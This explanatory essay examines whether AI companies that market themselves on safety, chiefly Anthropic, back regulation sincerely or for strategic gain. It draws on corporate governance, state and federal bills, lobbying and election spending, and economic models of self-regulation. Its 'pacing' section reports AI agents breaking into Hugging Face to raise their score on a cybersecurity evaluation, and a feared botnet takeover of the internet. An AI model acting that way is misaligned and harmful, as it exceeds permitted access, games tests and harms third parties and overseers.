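# Why AI companies that market themselves as responsible support more oversight, and whether their safety positions are strategic

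## What is the dispute over safety-branded AI companies about?

Companies that build artificial intelligence disagree about how far governments should regulate them. Some resist binding rules. A few, of which Anthropic is the best known, warn that advanced AI could do enormous harm, present their concern about that risk as a reason to trust them, and ask for laws that would bind both them and their competitors. Supporters mostly accept the companies' stated reasons, while critics think the companies want rules because they expect to profit from them. The dispute matters to lawmakers because they get much of their knowledge of the technology from the companies and have to decide how far to discount the advice.

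A safety-branded company presents its concern about AI risk as a main reason to buy from it, work for it or trust it. The term applies whether or not the concern is sincere. A commercial-first company sells AI mainly on capability, price or reach, and does not make safety central to its identity. Either kind can be a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable current models.

### The exchange of October 2025

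The dispute became public with a speech by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, at a conference in Berkeley. He published the text in his newsletter on October 13, 2025. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) described current AI systems as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" and called himself "deeply afraid". His proposals were mild compared with his language. He argued that people worried about jobs should force AI companies to share economic data, and that people worried about misaligned systems (ones whose goals differ from what their makers intended) should force the companies to publish details about those systems.

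David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, replied on X the next day. Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". The White House had earlier backed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which Anthropic called "too blunt", according to Axios' *New AI battle* (2025). After the Senate struck out the moratorium, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California transparency bill. Nolan (2025) noted in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that no other major AI lab had done so.

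Clark called the attack "perplexing". In remarks The Decoder collected in *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, he said Anthropic agreed with the administration on most things and would have preferred one federal standard, but that Congress moves slowly. He compared the California rules to food and medicine labels, and argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could help everyone.

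A week after Sacks's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered at more length in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with yearly revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had itself proposed an early version of the exemption. He added that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so "damaging that ecosystem makes no sense for us". He also claimed that Anthropic gives up significant revenue by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control.

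Nearly everyone in the dispute had a financial interest in it. Reid Hoffman, who called Anthropic "one of the good guys", is a partner at a venture firm that has invested in it. Elon Musk, who endorsed Sacks's side, runs the competing developer xAI. In *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*, 404 Media thought Clark's essay was self-serving, because frightening talk about AI makes the companies building it look more powerful and valuable. But it also thought Sacks and Musk were poorly placed to accuse anyone of regulatory capture, since they had gained influence over AI policy by working directly for the president. Axios questioned whether both sides were hypocritical, since Sacks and his colleagues came from Silicon Valley money and were accusing someone else of bending policy for gain, while Anthropic claimed to fear a technology on which it was spending billions.

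### What the companies' legal forms oblige them to do

Defenders of Anthropic and OpenAI often point to the companies' unusual corporate structures, but these structures require less than their names suggest.

Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet are ordinary listed corporations, large conglomerates with AI as one business among several. Their directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. They can spend money on safety if they judge it good for the firm, but they have less freedom when someone offers to buy the company. The law professor Stavros Gadinis, quoted in ABC News's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), says that even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong person to own it, his offer was so high that refusing would have breached their duties. A statement of good intentions does not change these duties, and the motto "Don't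 Be Evil", which Google printed in its 2004 prospectus, never bound the company.

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also names a public purpose. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, Anthropic explains that it must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Nobody has fixed how much weight each gets, and experts told ABC News that the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Delaware also lets only stockholders sue to enforce the balance, so a member of the public harmed by a model could not use this duty against the board. The corporate form mainly gives directors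 discretion. If shareholders object, a board can legally defend turning down a profitable but dangerous product, and it can usually defend launching one too.

Anthropic has added a second mechanism, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which owns a single special share. The share has no claim on profits, but it lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the board. The trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists four trustees as of October 2026, with a fifth seat empty: Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, the foreign-policy specialist Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. None of them is best known for work on AI safety. The share carries no vote on other stockholder business,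 so any influence the trustees have over a product launch comes through the directors they choose.

The founders keep a good deal of power as well. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds another single share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Public investors hold the other 49.9%. They bought in when Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in November 2026, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* fairly describes the result as insulation from investor pressure, but that is different from control by the Trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading that the founders and employees together can overrule the trustees, and that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety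 body".

OpenAI arrived at a similar structure more gradually. It began as a nonprofit in 2015 and in 2019 set up a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* puts the cap at 100 times the value of the original stake, with anything beyond that going to the nonprofit. In October 2025 OpenAI removed the cap and turned the arm into a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI called the result the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry.

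Two state attorneys general influenced the terms of OpenAI's restructuring. The Delaware Attorney General (2025), Kathy Jennings, made her consent conditional, with the stated aims of putting OpenAI's safety mission before the new corporation's financial interests and keeping the nonprofit in control. California's attorney general obtained written commitments in the *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025). The nonprofit may appoint and remove the corporation's directors, and its Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a new product. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, stresses that OpenAI's directors may not consider stockholders' financial interests at all when they decide a safety question.

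On paper, OpenAI's directors have less discretion than Anthropic's, who must weigh those interests. OpenAI's operating company has the same legal form as Anthropic and must also meet the states' conditions, so it is hard to accept the claim in Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) that Anthropic's benefit duty is "a bigger deal than OpenAI's nonprofit foundation". It is unclear whether these legal duties matter in practice. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. At the time of the restructuring, the two boards had the same members except for the computer scientist Zico Kolter, who heads the safety committee and sits only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI promised to add at least one more nonprofit-only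 director within a year.

Open-weight developers share a way of releasing models, though they are sometimes treated as a further type of company. They publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and run the model. Meta and several Chinese firms have done this, and a company of any legal form can. The practice creates no duty of care by itself, but the developer cannot recall a model after release, so any rule that assumes continuing control over users will affect such a firm differently.

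None of these forms requires a company to ask for regulation or bars it from lobbying against regulation. A benefit corporation could legally fight every AI bill in the country on the theory that fast progress benefits humanity most. The forms determine who makes decisions and what they may consider. They allow a board to keep an expensive promise, but they are only indirect evidence of the company's motives.

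### Kinds of oversight, from lightest to heaviest

"Supporting regulation" can mean almost anything until somebody names the rule. Oversight covers every outside check on a developer, and the kinds differ a great deal in how much they take out of the developer's hands:

1. Disclosure: the developer must publish information about its conduct. SB 53 makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols.
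2. Incident reporting: the developer must tell the authorities when something goes wrong. SB 53 also has developers report critical safety incidents to California's emergency services office.
3. Testing: the developer must look for dangerous behavior before anything has gone wrong. The European Union's AI Act demands adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful output, for the most capable general-purpose models.
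4. Independent audit: an outsider checks whether the developer did what it was supposed to do. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required an outside audit every year.
5. Liability: a court can make the developer pay for harm. Ordinary tort law, under which injured people sue for damages, already does this in principle.
6. Power to block a release: the product stays off the market until an authority agrees. American drug makers need the approval of the Food and Drug Administration before they can sell a new medicine.

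Liability fits the order least well. It involves no specific rules in advance and applies only after harm occurs, but one large judgment could cost a company more than decades of paperwork. OpenAI's safety committee has a power similar to the last item on the list, but the committee belongs to OpenAI's nonprofit. It is closer to self-regulation, meaning rules without legal force that companies write for themselves or agree on with each other. In this case, however, two attorneys general can go to court over broken promises.

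Clark's speech and the bill that provoked Sacks both called for disclosure, which is a light form of regulation. A company could campaign for light regulation for years while resisting anything that might stop a launch, and it would still be accurate to call it a supporter of regulation.

### Regulatory capture, and why support proves little

Sacks's phrase comes from economics. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler rejected the assumption that governments regulate an industry mainly to protect the public. He concluded that as a rule "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He argued that the state can do things for a business that the business cannot do for itself, above all keep out new competitors, and that politicians will provide these favors in exchange for votes and money. The public seldom stops them because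 the gains go to a few firms that care a great deal, while the costs are spread across everyone else. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies the argument to technology law and expects companies such as Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to constrain them.

Regulatory capture is regulation shaped to serve the regulated industry, or some firms in it, rather than the public. The accusation here concerns one firm rather than an industry acting together, since Anthropic was the only major lab to back SB 53. Capture describes whom a rule serves, and a company may push for a self-serving rule while honestly believing that it protects the world. Sacks's accusation therefore contains two claims, that the rules favor Anthropic and that Anthropic wants them for that reason, and evidence for the first is not by itself evidence for the second.

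The second claim needs a definition that does not depend on knowing a firm's private motives. A position is strategic if the firm would drop it once it stopped being commercially useful, and sincere if the firm would keep it at a net commercial cost. A sincere position can also be profitable, so evidence that a company gains from a rule does not show that its support is strategic. A sincere company can still be open to other criticism. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it", but also reported the view of the commentator Liron Shapira, who accepts that Anthropic's staff are genuinely worried but calls the company's mission hypocritical because, by building AI, it makes it acceptable for anybody to do so.

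Strategic and sincere firms will often take the same position on a rule. A strategic firm supports a rule if it would raise the firm's profit. A sincere firm would support that rule too, so support for a profitable rule doesn't show which kind of firm it is. But a sincere firm also values the added safety for its own sake, and will support a rule that lowers its profit if the safety is worth more to it than the lost profit. The two kinds of firm take different positions only in that case.

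Endorsing a rule is stronger evidence of a firm's sincerity when the rule would cost the firm money, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an observer starts at even odds that a firm is sincere. If the rule is profitable, and sincere and strategic firms alike would endorse it nine times in ten, an endorsement leaves the odds unchanged. If the rule is costly, and a sincere firm would endorse it six times in ten but a strategic one only once in ten, an endorsement raises the odds that the firm is sincere to six to one.

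The cost is also hard for outsiders to see. For a safety-branded firm, *p* includes the brand: customers and recruits came partly because of the company's stance, and opposing a popular safety law might drive some of them away. Axios observed that Anthropic's work on regulation may help it recruit researchers who put safety first. Supporting a rule can therefore be profitable even when compliance is expensive, which makes safety-branded firms' endorsements harder to interpret than those of other firms. Opposition is no easier to interpret, because a firm may fight a bill to protect its margins or because the bill is badly drafted and would make nobody safer.

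Better evidence has to come from situations in which a strategic firm and a sincere one would probably behave differently. Four tests look for them, and they apply to every company alike:

- Whom does the rule burden, the firm that asks for it or mainly its rivals?
- Does the firm's private lobbying match its public words?
- What has the firm given up for its position?
- Does the firm hold its position when that becomes expensive?

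## Do safety-branded companies in fact support more oversight than other AI firms?

On the public record they do, but the evidence is mostly about Anthropic. From 2025 on, Anthropic endorsed state AI bills that other frontier developers opposed or took no position on, and it fought the first attempt in Congress to override state laws. OpenAI, Google and Meta did roughly the reverse. The gap narrowed in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, began asking for outside testing of frontier models. The divide was never very clear either, since Elon Musk gave the plainest endorsement of the toughest California bill.

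### State bills

SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to assess their most powerful models before release and undergo yearly audits. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, lists OpenAI, Google and Meta as opponents. Google warned of fragmented regulation, Meta called the requirements overly broad, and OpenAI argued that the bill might drive advanced research abroad and so harm national security. The positions companies registered on the bill sound milder. Google chose "oppose unless amended", Meta "concerns" and Anthropic "support if amended". After lawmakers softened the bill, partly in response to Anthropic, Amodei wrote to the governor that its "benefits likely outweigh its costs", which falls a little short of an endorsement.

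Musk wrote that the bill was "a tough call" but that California "should probably pass" it, and added that he had advocated AI regulation for over 20 years. So in 2024 the head of a commercial-first company supported a demanding bill more openly than the head of the safety-branded one did.

SB 53, the 2025 successor bill, requires much less. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, calls it "very light-touch". The bill's main duties apply to developers that pass the revenue threshold and train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish safety protocols that cover catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a report with each new model and report critical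 safety incidents within 15 days. The bill sets no safety standard, but a company must explain whether and how it manages the risk and then follow what it has published.

Before Anthropic endorsed the bill on September 8, 2025, lawmakers had dropped independent audits due to begin in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and lowered the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company above the threshold. In its endorsement, Anthropic (2025) acknowledged that the bill would formalize practices the company already followed, but it also wanted developers to disclose more about their tests and regulators to have the power to update the rules.

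Anthropic gave up little by endorsing the bill, because it was already doing most of what the bill required. But so were its competitors. Anthropic named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies with similar practices, and none of them endorsed the bill. OpenAI opposed it, and Meta called it a step in the right direction only after the legislature had passed it. The burden of compliance therefore can't explain much of the difference in the companies' positions.

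Trade associations did much of the opposing. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, took an "oppose unless amended" position on SB 53, as did TechNet, another industry group. In 2025, groups with ties to Google and Meta also asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, according to the Future of Life Institute. Companies can oppose a bill through an association without signing anything themselves, so a count of company letters probably understates the opposition. Anthropic's Jack Clark also criticized RAISE while the state was considering it, which weakens the company's record of supporting oversight.

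In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed most sharply over Illinois's SB 3444, a bill to shield AI developers from liability. OpenAI backed it and Anthropic opposed it. Anthropic supported a different Illinois bill that would require third-party audits, a requirement that California had removed from SB 53. Their positions on SB 3444 are the most informative, because the liability shield would have protected Anthropic too. A company that cared only about its own legal costs would have supported the shield or stayed silent, unless it expected to gain more from the contrast with OpenAI.

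OpenAI has generally asked states to pass uniform laws. Chris Lehane, who leads its policy work, calls this "reverse federalism." If enough states pass the same law, companies get something close to a national standard without waiting for Congress. This is a form of support for regulation, and it would spare every developer the expense of conflicting rules. But it conflicts with Anthropic's practice of backing successively tougher bills, because a state that has agreed to copy its neighbors' law has little room to add audits.

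### Federal law and the states

The companies also disagree about whether federal law should override state AI laws, which is called preemption, or set a minimum standard that states can exceed. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google and Meta all supported preemption in 2025, arguing that a patchwork of state rules would slow innovation. Anthropic opposed it and lobbied against the budget bill that contained the ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The institute found no public position from xAI.

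Anthropic and OpenAI would both prefer a federal standard to state laws, but they differed over what should happen until one exists. The moratorium would have stopped states from regulating AI without putting any federal rules in place, and Anthropic preferred an imperfect state law to having no rules.

The issue came back in 2026 with the Great American AI Act, a federal bill with its own preemption clause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, grants that the newer preemption proposals at least offer something in return, but would allow only the narrowest override. He quotes Amodei as saying that a federal bill should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", where "primarily" leaves some room for exceptions. Amodei later conceded that the preemption clause in a leaked federal legislative text from Anthropic was too broad, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language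 report *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026).

Anthropic's own federal framework, published in June 2026, moved well beyond disclosure. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) compared Amodei's proposals with those of Altman and of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. All three men wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release, and all three wanted a body that could limit access to the most dangerous ones. They also shared a dislike of state-by-state rules. They disagreed about who should have the last word:

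- Amodei wanted something like the Federal Aviation Administration, a government agency able to block a release from its first day.
- Hassabis preferred the model of FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves under federal supervision. The industry would pay for it, and reviews would start as voluntary but could become a condition of selling.
- Altman proposed an international forum led by the United States, on the pattern of the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would certify countries and companies and use access to frontier models as leverage.

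Only Amodei's proposal gives a government a veto at the start, so the companies still rank as they did in 2025, but the gap between them is much smaller. In 2024 Google and OpenAI fought a state bill that called for evaluations before release. Two years later their leaders were proposing such evaluations for the whole country. By then the federal government had begun to act without a statute. Axios notes that it intervened twice that summer to restrict or delay frontier models, first Anthropic's and then OpenAI's. Improvised controls like these make a predictable system more attractive, even to a company that would rather have no controls.

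### The two "pacing" essays

A security failure at OpenAI in July 2026 also changed the discussion. Its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training. He then said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Semafor reported that OpenAI and Anthropic backed a petition in which 1,224 AI workers asked for regulation to "pace the frontier". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, arguing that superintelligence should not belong to a few institutions. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) argued that Altman was trying to take both sides, because he was discussing tools for a slowdown with the White House while OpenAI backed investment in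 open AI systems.

Amodei published his first essay on the subject on September 12. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. By "pacing" he meant taking enough time to make each model safe and have outsiders confirm it, without halting training. He proposed three steps:

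1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access to its work, roughly like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law would otherwise stand in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone and asked governments to impose it on the others.

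*'Dario is right'* (Brewster, 2026) reports that replies came within hours, with Altman writing, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and Musk writing, "Dario is right." *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) adds that Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also agreed, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dissented and Washington dismissed the idea as a hoax. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) was suspicious of the agreement. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was about to sell shares, and he asked whether the industry should police itself at all. His objection applies most to the second step, in which competitors would help set the speed limit, and less to a rule that a government writes and enforces.

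The second essay, published on November 30, moved closer to legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, listed five principles for a federal law on frontier AI. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes them in some detail:

1. Risk assessment. A company assesses the risks whenever it starts to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
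2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies, or firms they license, test each frontier model for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government can block a release, and can also block training or internal use.
3. Embedded evaluators. Every frontier company has to admit the kind of outside team that Anthropic accepted in September.
4. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems improve AI systems without human involvement. A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to build the next one.
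5. Pacing. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry. Parekh describes this as a set of capability thresholds that a model could not pass without matching gains in safety and security.

Amodei's proposal goes much further than SB 53. Most of the dangers he describes could arise inside a company before it releases anything, and the power to stop training would cover them. SB 53 requires summaries of internal risk assessments but gives nobody the power to stop training because of them. Amodei also wrote that compliance with a safety law should not protect a company from lawsuits, which is consistent with Anthropic's opposition to the Illinois shield. He asked for a stricter speed limit than the one Anthropic follows voluntarily. Parekh, citing Reuters, puts the proposed legal wait at 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has adopted for itself.

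The essay's value as evidence depends partly on whether its proposals could become law. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything Congress passed. A company risks less by asking for a strict law that a president is likely to veto than by supporting a mild one that a governor is about to sign, so the positions on SB 53 and SB 3444 deserve more weight than either essay.

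### Lobbying totals

Federal lobbying disclosures show that all of these companies are spending more or less heavily in Washington, and that the safety-branded one is no exception. For the second quarter of 2026, Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) gives these totals:

| Company | Federal lobbying, April to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | $5.99 million |
| Google | $3.57 million |
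| Microsoft | $2.69 million |
| Anthropic | nearly $2 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |

Anthropic spent more than $3.5 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, compared with $3.1 million in all of 2025. OpenAI spent $2.22 million in the same period, nearly double its earlier level, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which relays the Financial Times. Anthropic's spending has grown faster than OpenAI's, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in previous years.

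The increase continued over the summer. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta was again the largest spender among the big technology companies in the third quarter, at $5.9 million. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the news division of the watchdog group POGO, puts the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, 23% more than in the previous quarter. The published figures are not fully consistent. POGO's percentage implies that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter. Subtracting the two labs' $3.17 million leaves nearly $3 million for Nvidia, yet *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic alone outspent Nvidia that quarter. The counts may treat outside lobbying firms differently.

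These totals don't show what a company asked for, because the disclosures don't distinguish money spent to strengthen a bill from money spent to kill it. The subjects the companies list help only slightly. Anthropic reported lobbying on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards; OpenAI on copyright, cloud computing, cybersecurity and privacy; and Meta on children's safety online, AI transparency and energy, among other things. Anthropic also lobbied on defense procurement, where it is simply a vendor.

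### Money in the 2026 elections

Election spending is easier to interpret, because the groups behind it announce their aims. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two networks of super PACs that fought over AI in the 2026 midterms. Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors. Public First, the network around Public First Action, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

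Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman and co-author of the RAISE Act, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of voters' views on regulation.

Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. Its largest expense in a competitive race was $4.8 million, spent through two linked super PACs, to support Republican Darline Graham, who lost South Carolina's Senate race. Most Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races also lost, in a good year for Democrats generally. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million and finished with just over $20 million. Altman had said in October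 that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The side that wants more regulation spent more than its opponents. In *The AI Factions*, Gage (2026) counts $72.3 million in spending by AI-focused super PACs up to November 6. Groups that favor safety rules or oppose the industry on populist grounds spent $44.4 million of that, and the Leading the Future side spent $27.9 million. Stan cites a different tracker with a total of $79 million. Either figure casts doubt on the claim Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action made to POGO in October that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Some of the $44.4 million is unrelated to Anthropic, though. In *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report that one of the populist groups, Tomorrow Together, won all six races it entered, but they caution that AI's effect on the congressional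 results is unclear.

The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) treats donors from both camps as one group. It counts over $180 million in gifts from AI developers, executives and investors to industry-affiliated groups before the midterms, and objects to so few donors having so much influence, whatever their goals. That is a reasonable concern about democracy, but the donors funded opposing policies, in line with their public positions. Anthropic's money went to candidates who favor safeguards, while the Brockmans' went to a network that wants to override state laws. Because the Brockmans gave as individuals, their gifts are weaker evidence about OpenAI than a company gift would be.

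### How much does the type of company explain?

The table puts the positions side by side. A dash marks a company that the comparison does not cover.

| Type and company | SB 1047, per the Future of Life Institute | SB 53 and RAISE | Federal preemption in 2025, per the Future of Life Institute | Slowing the frontier, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-branded lab: Anthropic | Sought changes, then leaned in favor | Endorsed SB 53, as Anthropic announced | Opposed | Proposed it, in Amodei's essay |
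| Mass-market lab: OpenAI | Opposed | Did not endorse SB 53, per Nolan | Supported | Altman agreed, per Brewster |
| Commercial-first lab: xAI | Musk supported it | Did not endorse SB 53, per Nolan | No public position found | Musk agreed, per Brewster |
| Diversified platform: Google | Opposed | Linked trade groups opposed RAISE, per the Future of Life Institute | Supported | Hassabis agreed, per Parekh |
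| Open-weight developer: Meta | Opposed | Linked trade groups opposed RAISE, per the Future of Life Institute | Supported | Zuckerberg disagreed, per Semafor |
| Investor: Andreessen Horowitz | — | Its founders fund a network that spent against a RAISE author, per Stan | — | Its founders' network wants light regulation, per Stan |
| Chipmaker: Nvidia | — | — | — | Huang dissented, per Parekh |

Anthropic's row is the most favorable to regulation, but no other frontier developer has built its identity on safety to the same degree, so the comparison rests on one company. Its five endorsements are not independent observations, because something else peculiar to Anthropic, such as its founders' beliefs or its mix of customers, could explain all of them.

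Size and basic product cannot explain why Anthropic and OpenAI split over SB 53, since both train closed frontier models and are large enough to fall under the bill. Both had also published safety frameworks by the time it was pending. Size may still matter over time. Anthropic's requests became stricter as it grew enormously between 2024 and 2026, which could be because a larger company finds strict rules easier to bear or because Anthropic became more alarmed as its models improved.

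Product differences explain more in other cases. Meta has released open-weight models, which gives it a practical reason to dislike rules that assume developers keep control of their models. But Google sells closed models and also opposed SB 1047. OpenAI serves a mass consumer market, while Anthropic sells mainly to businesses. OpenAI therefore has more individual users who might sue it, which could explain why the two companies split over the Illinois liability shield even if they care equally about safety.

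Investors do not seem to dictate companies' policy positions directly. Google owns a stake in Anthropic but supported the preemption that Anthropic fought. Investors could still matter through who chooses to invest. People who dislike regulation may avoid a company that asks for it, which leaves the company with less shareholder pressure to stop. Separating this effect from the effect of the brand would require a safety-branded developer with ordinary investors, and there has not been one.

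OpenAI's change of position is harder to explain by any fixed trait of the company. It opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and Altman agreed in September 2026 that frontier AI development needed pacing, but the company sold much the same kind of product at both times. In between, its own agents had attacked another company, the US government had delayed one of its models, and the public had turned against the industry. Musk has been even less consistent. He supported SB 1047 in 2024, sided with Sacks against Anthropic in October 2025, and declared Amodei right eleven months later, all while running the same commercial-first company.

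## Which firms prefer self-regulation to law, and why?

From 2023 to 2025 OpenAI and Google opposed or declined to endorse the main California AI bills, yet both signed every major safety pledge that governments offered them. Companies in other industries have behaved the same way. Economists' explanation is that a promise usually costs a company less than a statute, and if the promise satisfies enough people, legislators may never write the statute.

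### How voluntary restraint can head off a law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modeled the problem as a contest between companies and consumers. Consumers would gain from regulation, but getting it is expensive, because they have to organize and lobby for it. In a simplified version, the contest has three steps:

1. Companies decide how far to restrain themselves before anyone has organized against them.
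2. Consumers compare the extra protection a law would give them with the cost of campaigning for it.
3. If the extra protection is worth more than the campaign, they organize and get a law. Otherwise they do nothing, and the voluntary arrangement stands.

Let *L* be the value to consumers of the protection a law would give them, *V* the value of what companies provide voluntarily, and *K* the cost of a campaign. Consumers organize only if *L* − *V* is greater than *K*. Companies that want to avoid a law at the lowest cost will therefore raise *V* only to *L* − *K*.

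Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law would be worth 100 to consumers and campaigning for it would cost them 30. Companies then need to provide protection worth only 70, because that leaves consumers no worse off than if they had campaigned and won. Companies also avoid the most demanding part of the law. If an accident makes people angry and a campaign would cost only 10, companies have to provide 90. If a campaign would cost more than 100, they don't have to provide any protection. This strategy deters consumers from campaigning by making them better off, whereas companies usually deter competitors from entering a market by making entry less profitable.

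Maxwell and colleagues tested this idea on releases of toxic chemicals in the United States, using membership in conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation. When the threat grew, companies cut their releases. This is good evidence that companies respond to pressure, but weaker evidence that they were trying to prevent a law. Innes and Sam (2008) list other reasons for cutting pollution voluntarily, including avoiding boycotts, future liability and frequent inspections, and some of these would also matter more where environmental groups are strong.

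### Why companies break joint promises

In the model, companies can act together. In practice, each would like the others to regulate themselves while it does nothing, because if no law passes, the careless company escapes it too. Economists call this free riding.

The best-known test comes from the chemical industry. After a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the whole industry's reputation suffered. The main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a program every member had to adopt. Its codes contained more than 100 management practices but no pollution targets. A company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less office paper. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Chief executives signed a yearly self-assessment that no outsider had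 to check, and a decade later the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the program's members with chemical companies outside it. King and Lenox used the emissions reports that American factories must file by law, which covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. Only 130 of the companies belonged to the program in 1990, and 160 in 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business.

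Members started out dirtier than comparable companies, and in one statistical model they then improved more slowly than non-members. In a stricter model, which compares each company with itself before and after joining, the difference was not statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left during the period. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half, but King and Lenox found no evidence that membership in the program helped.

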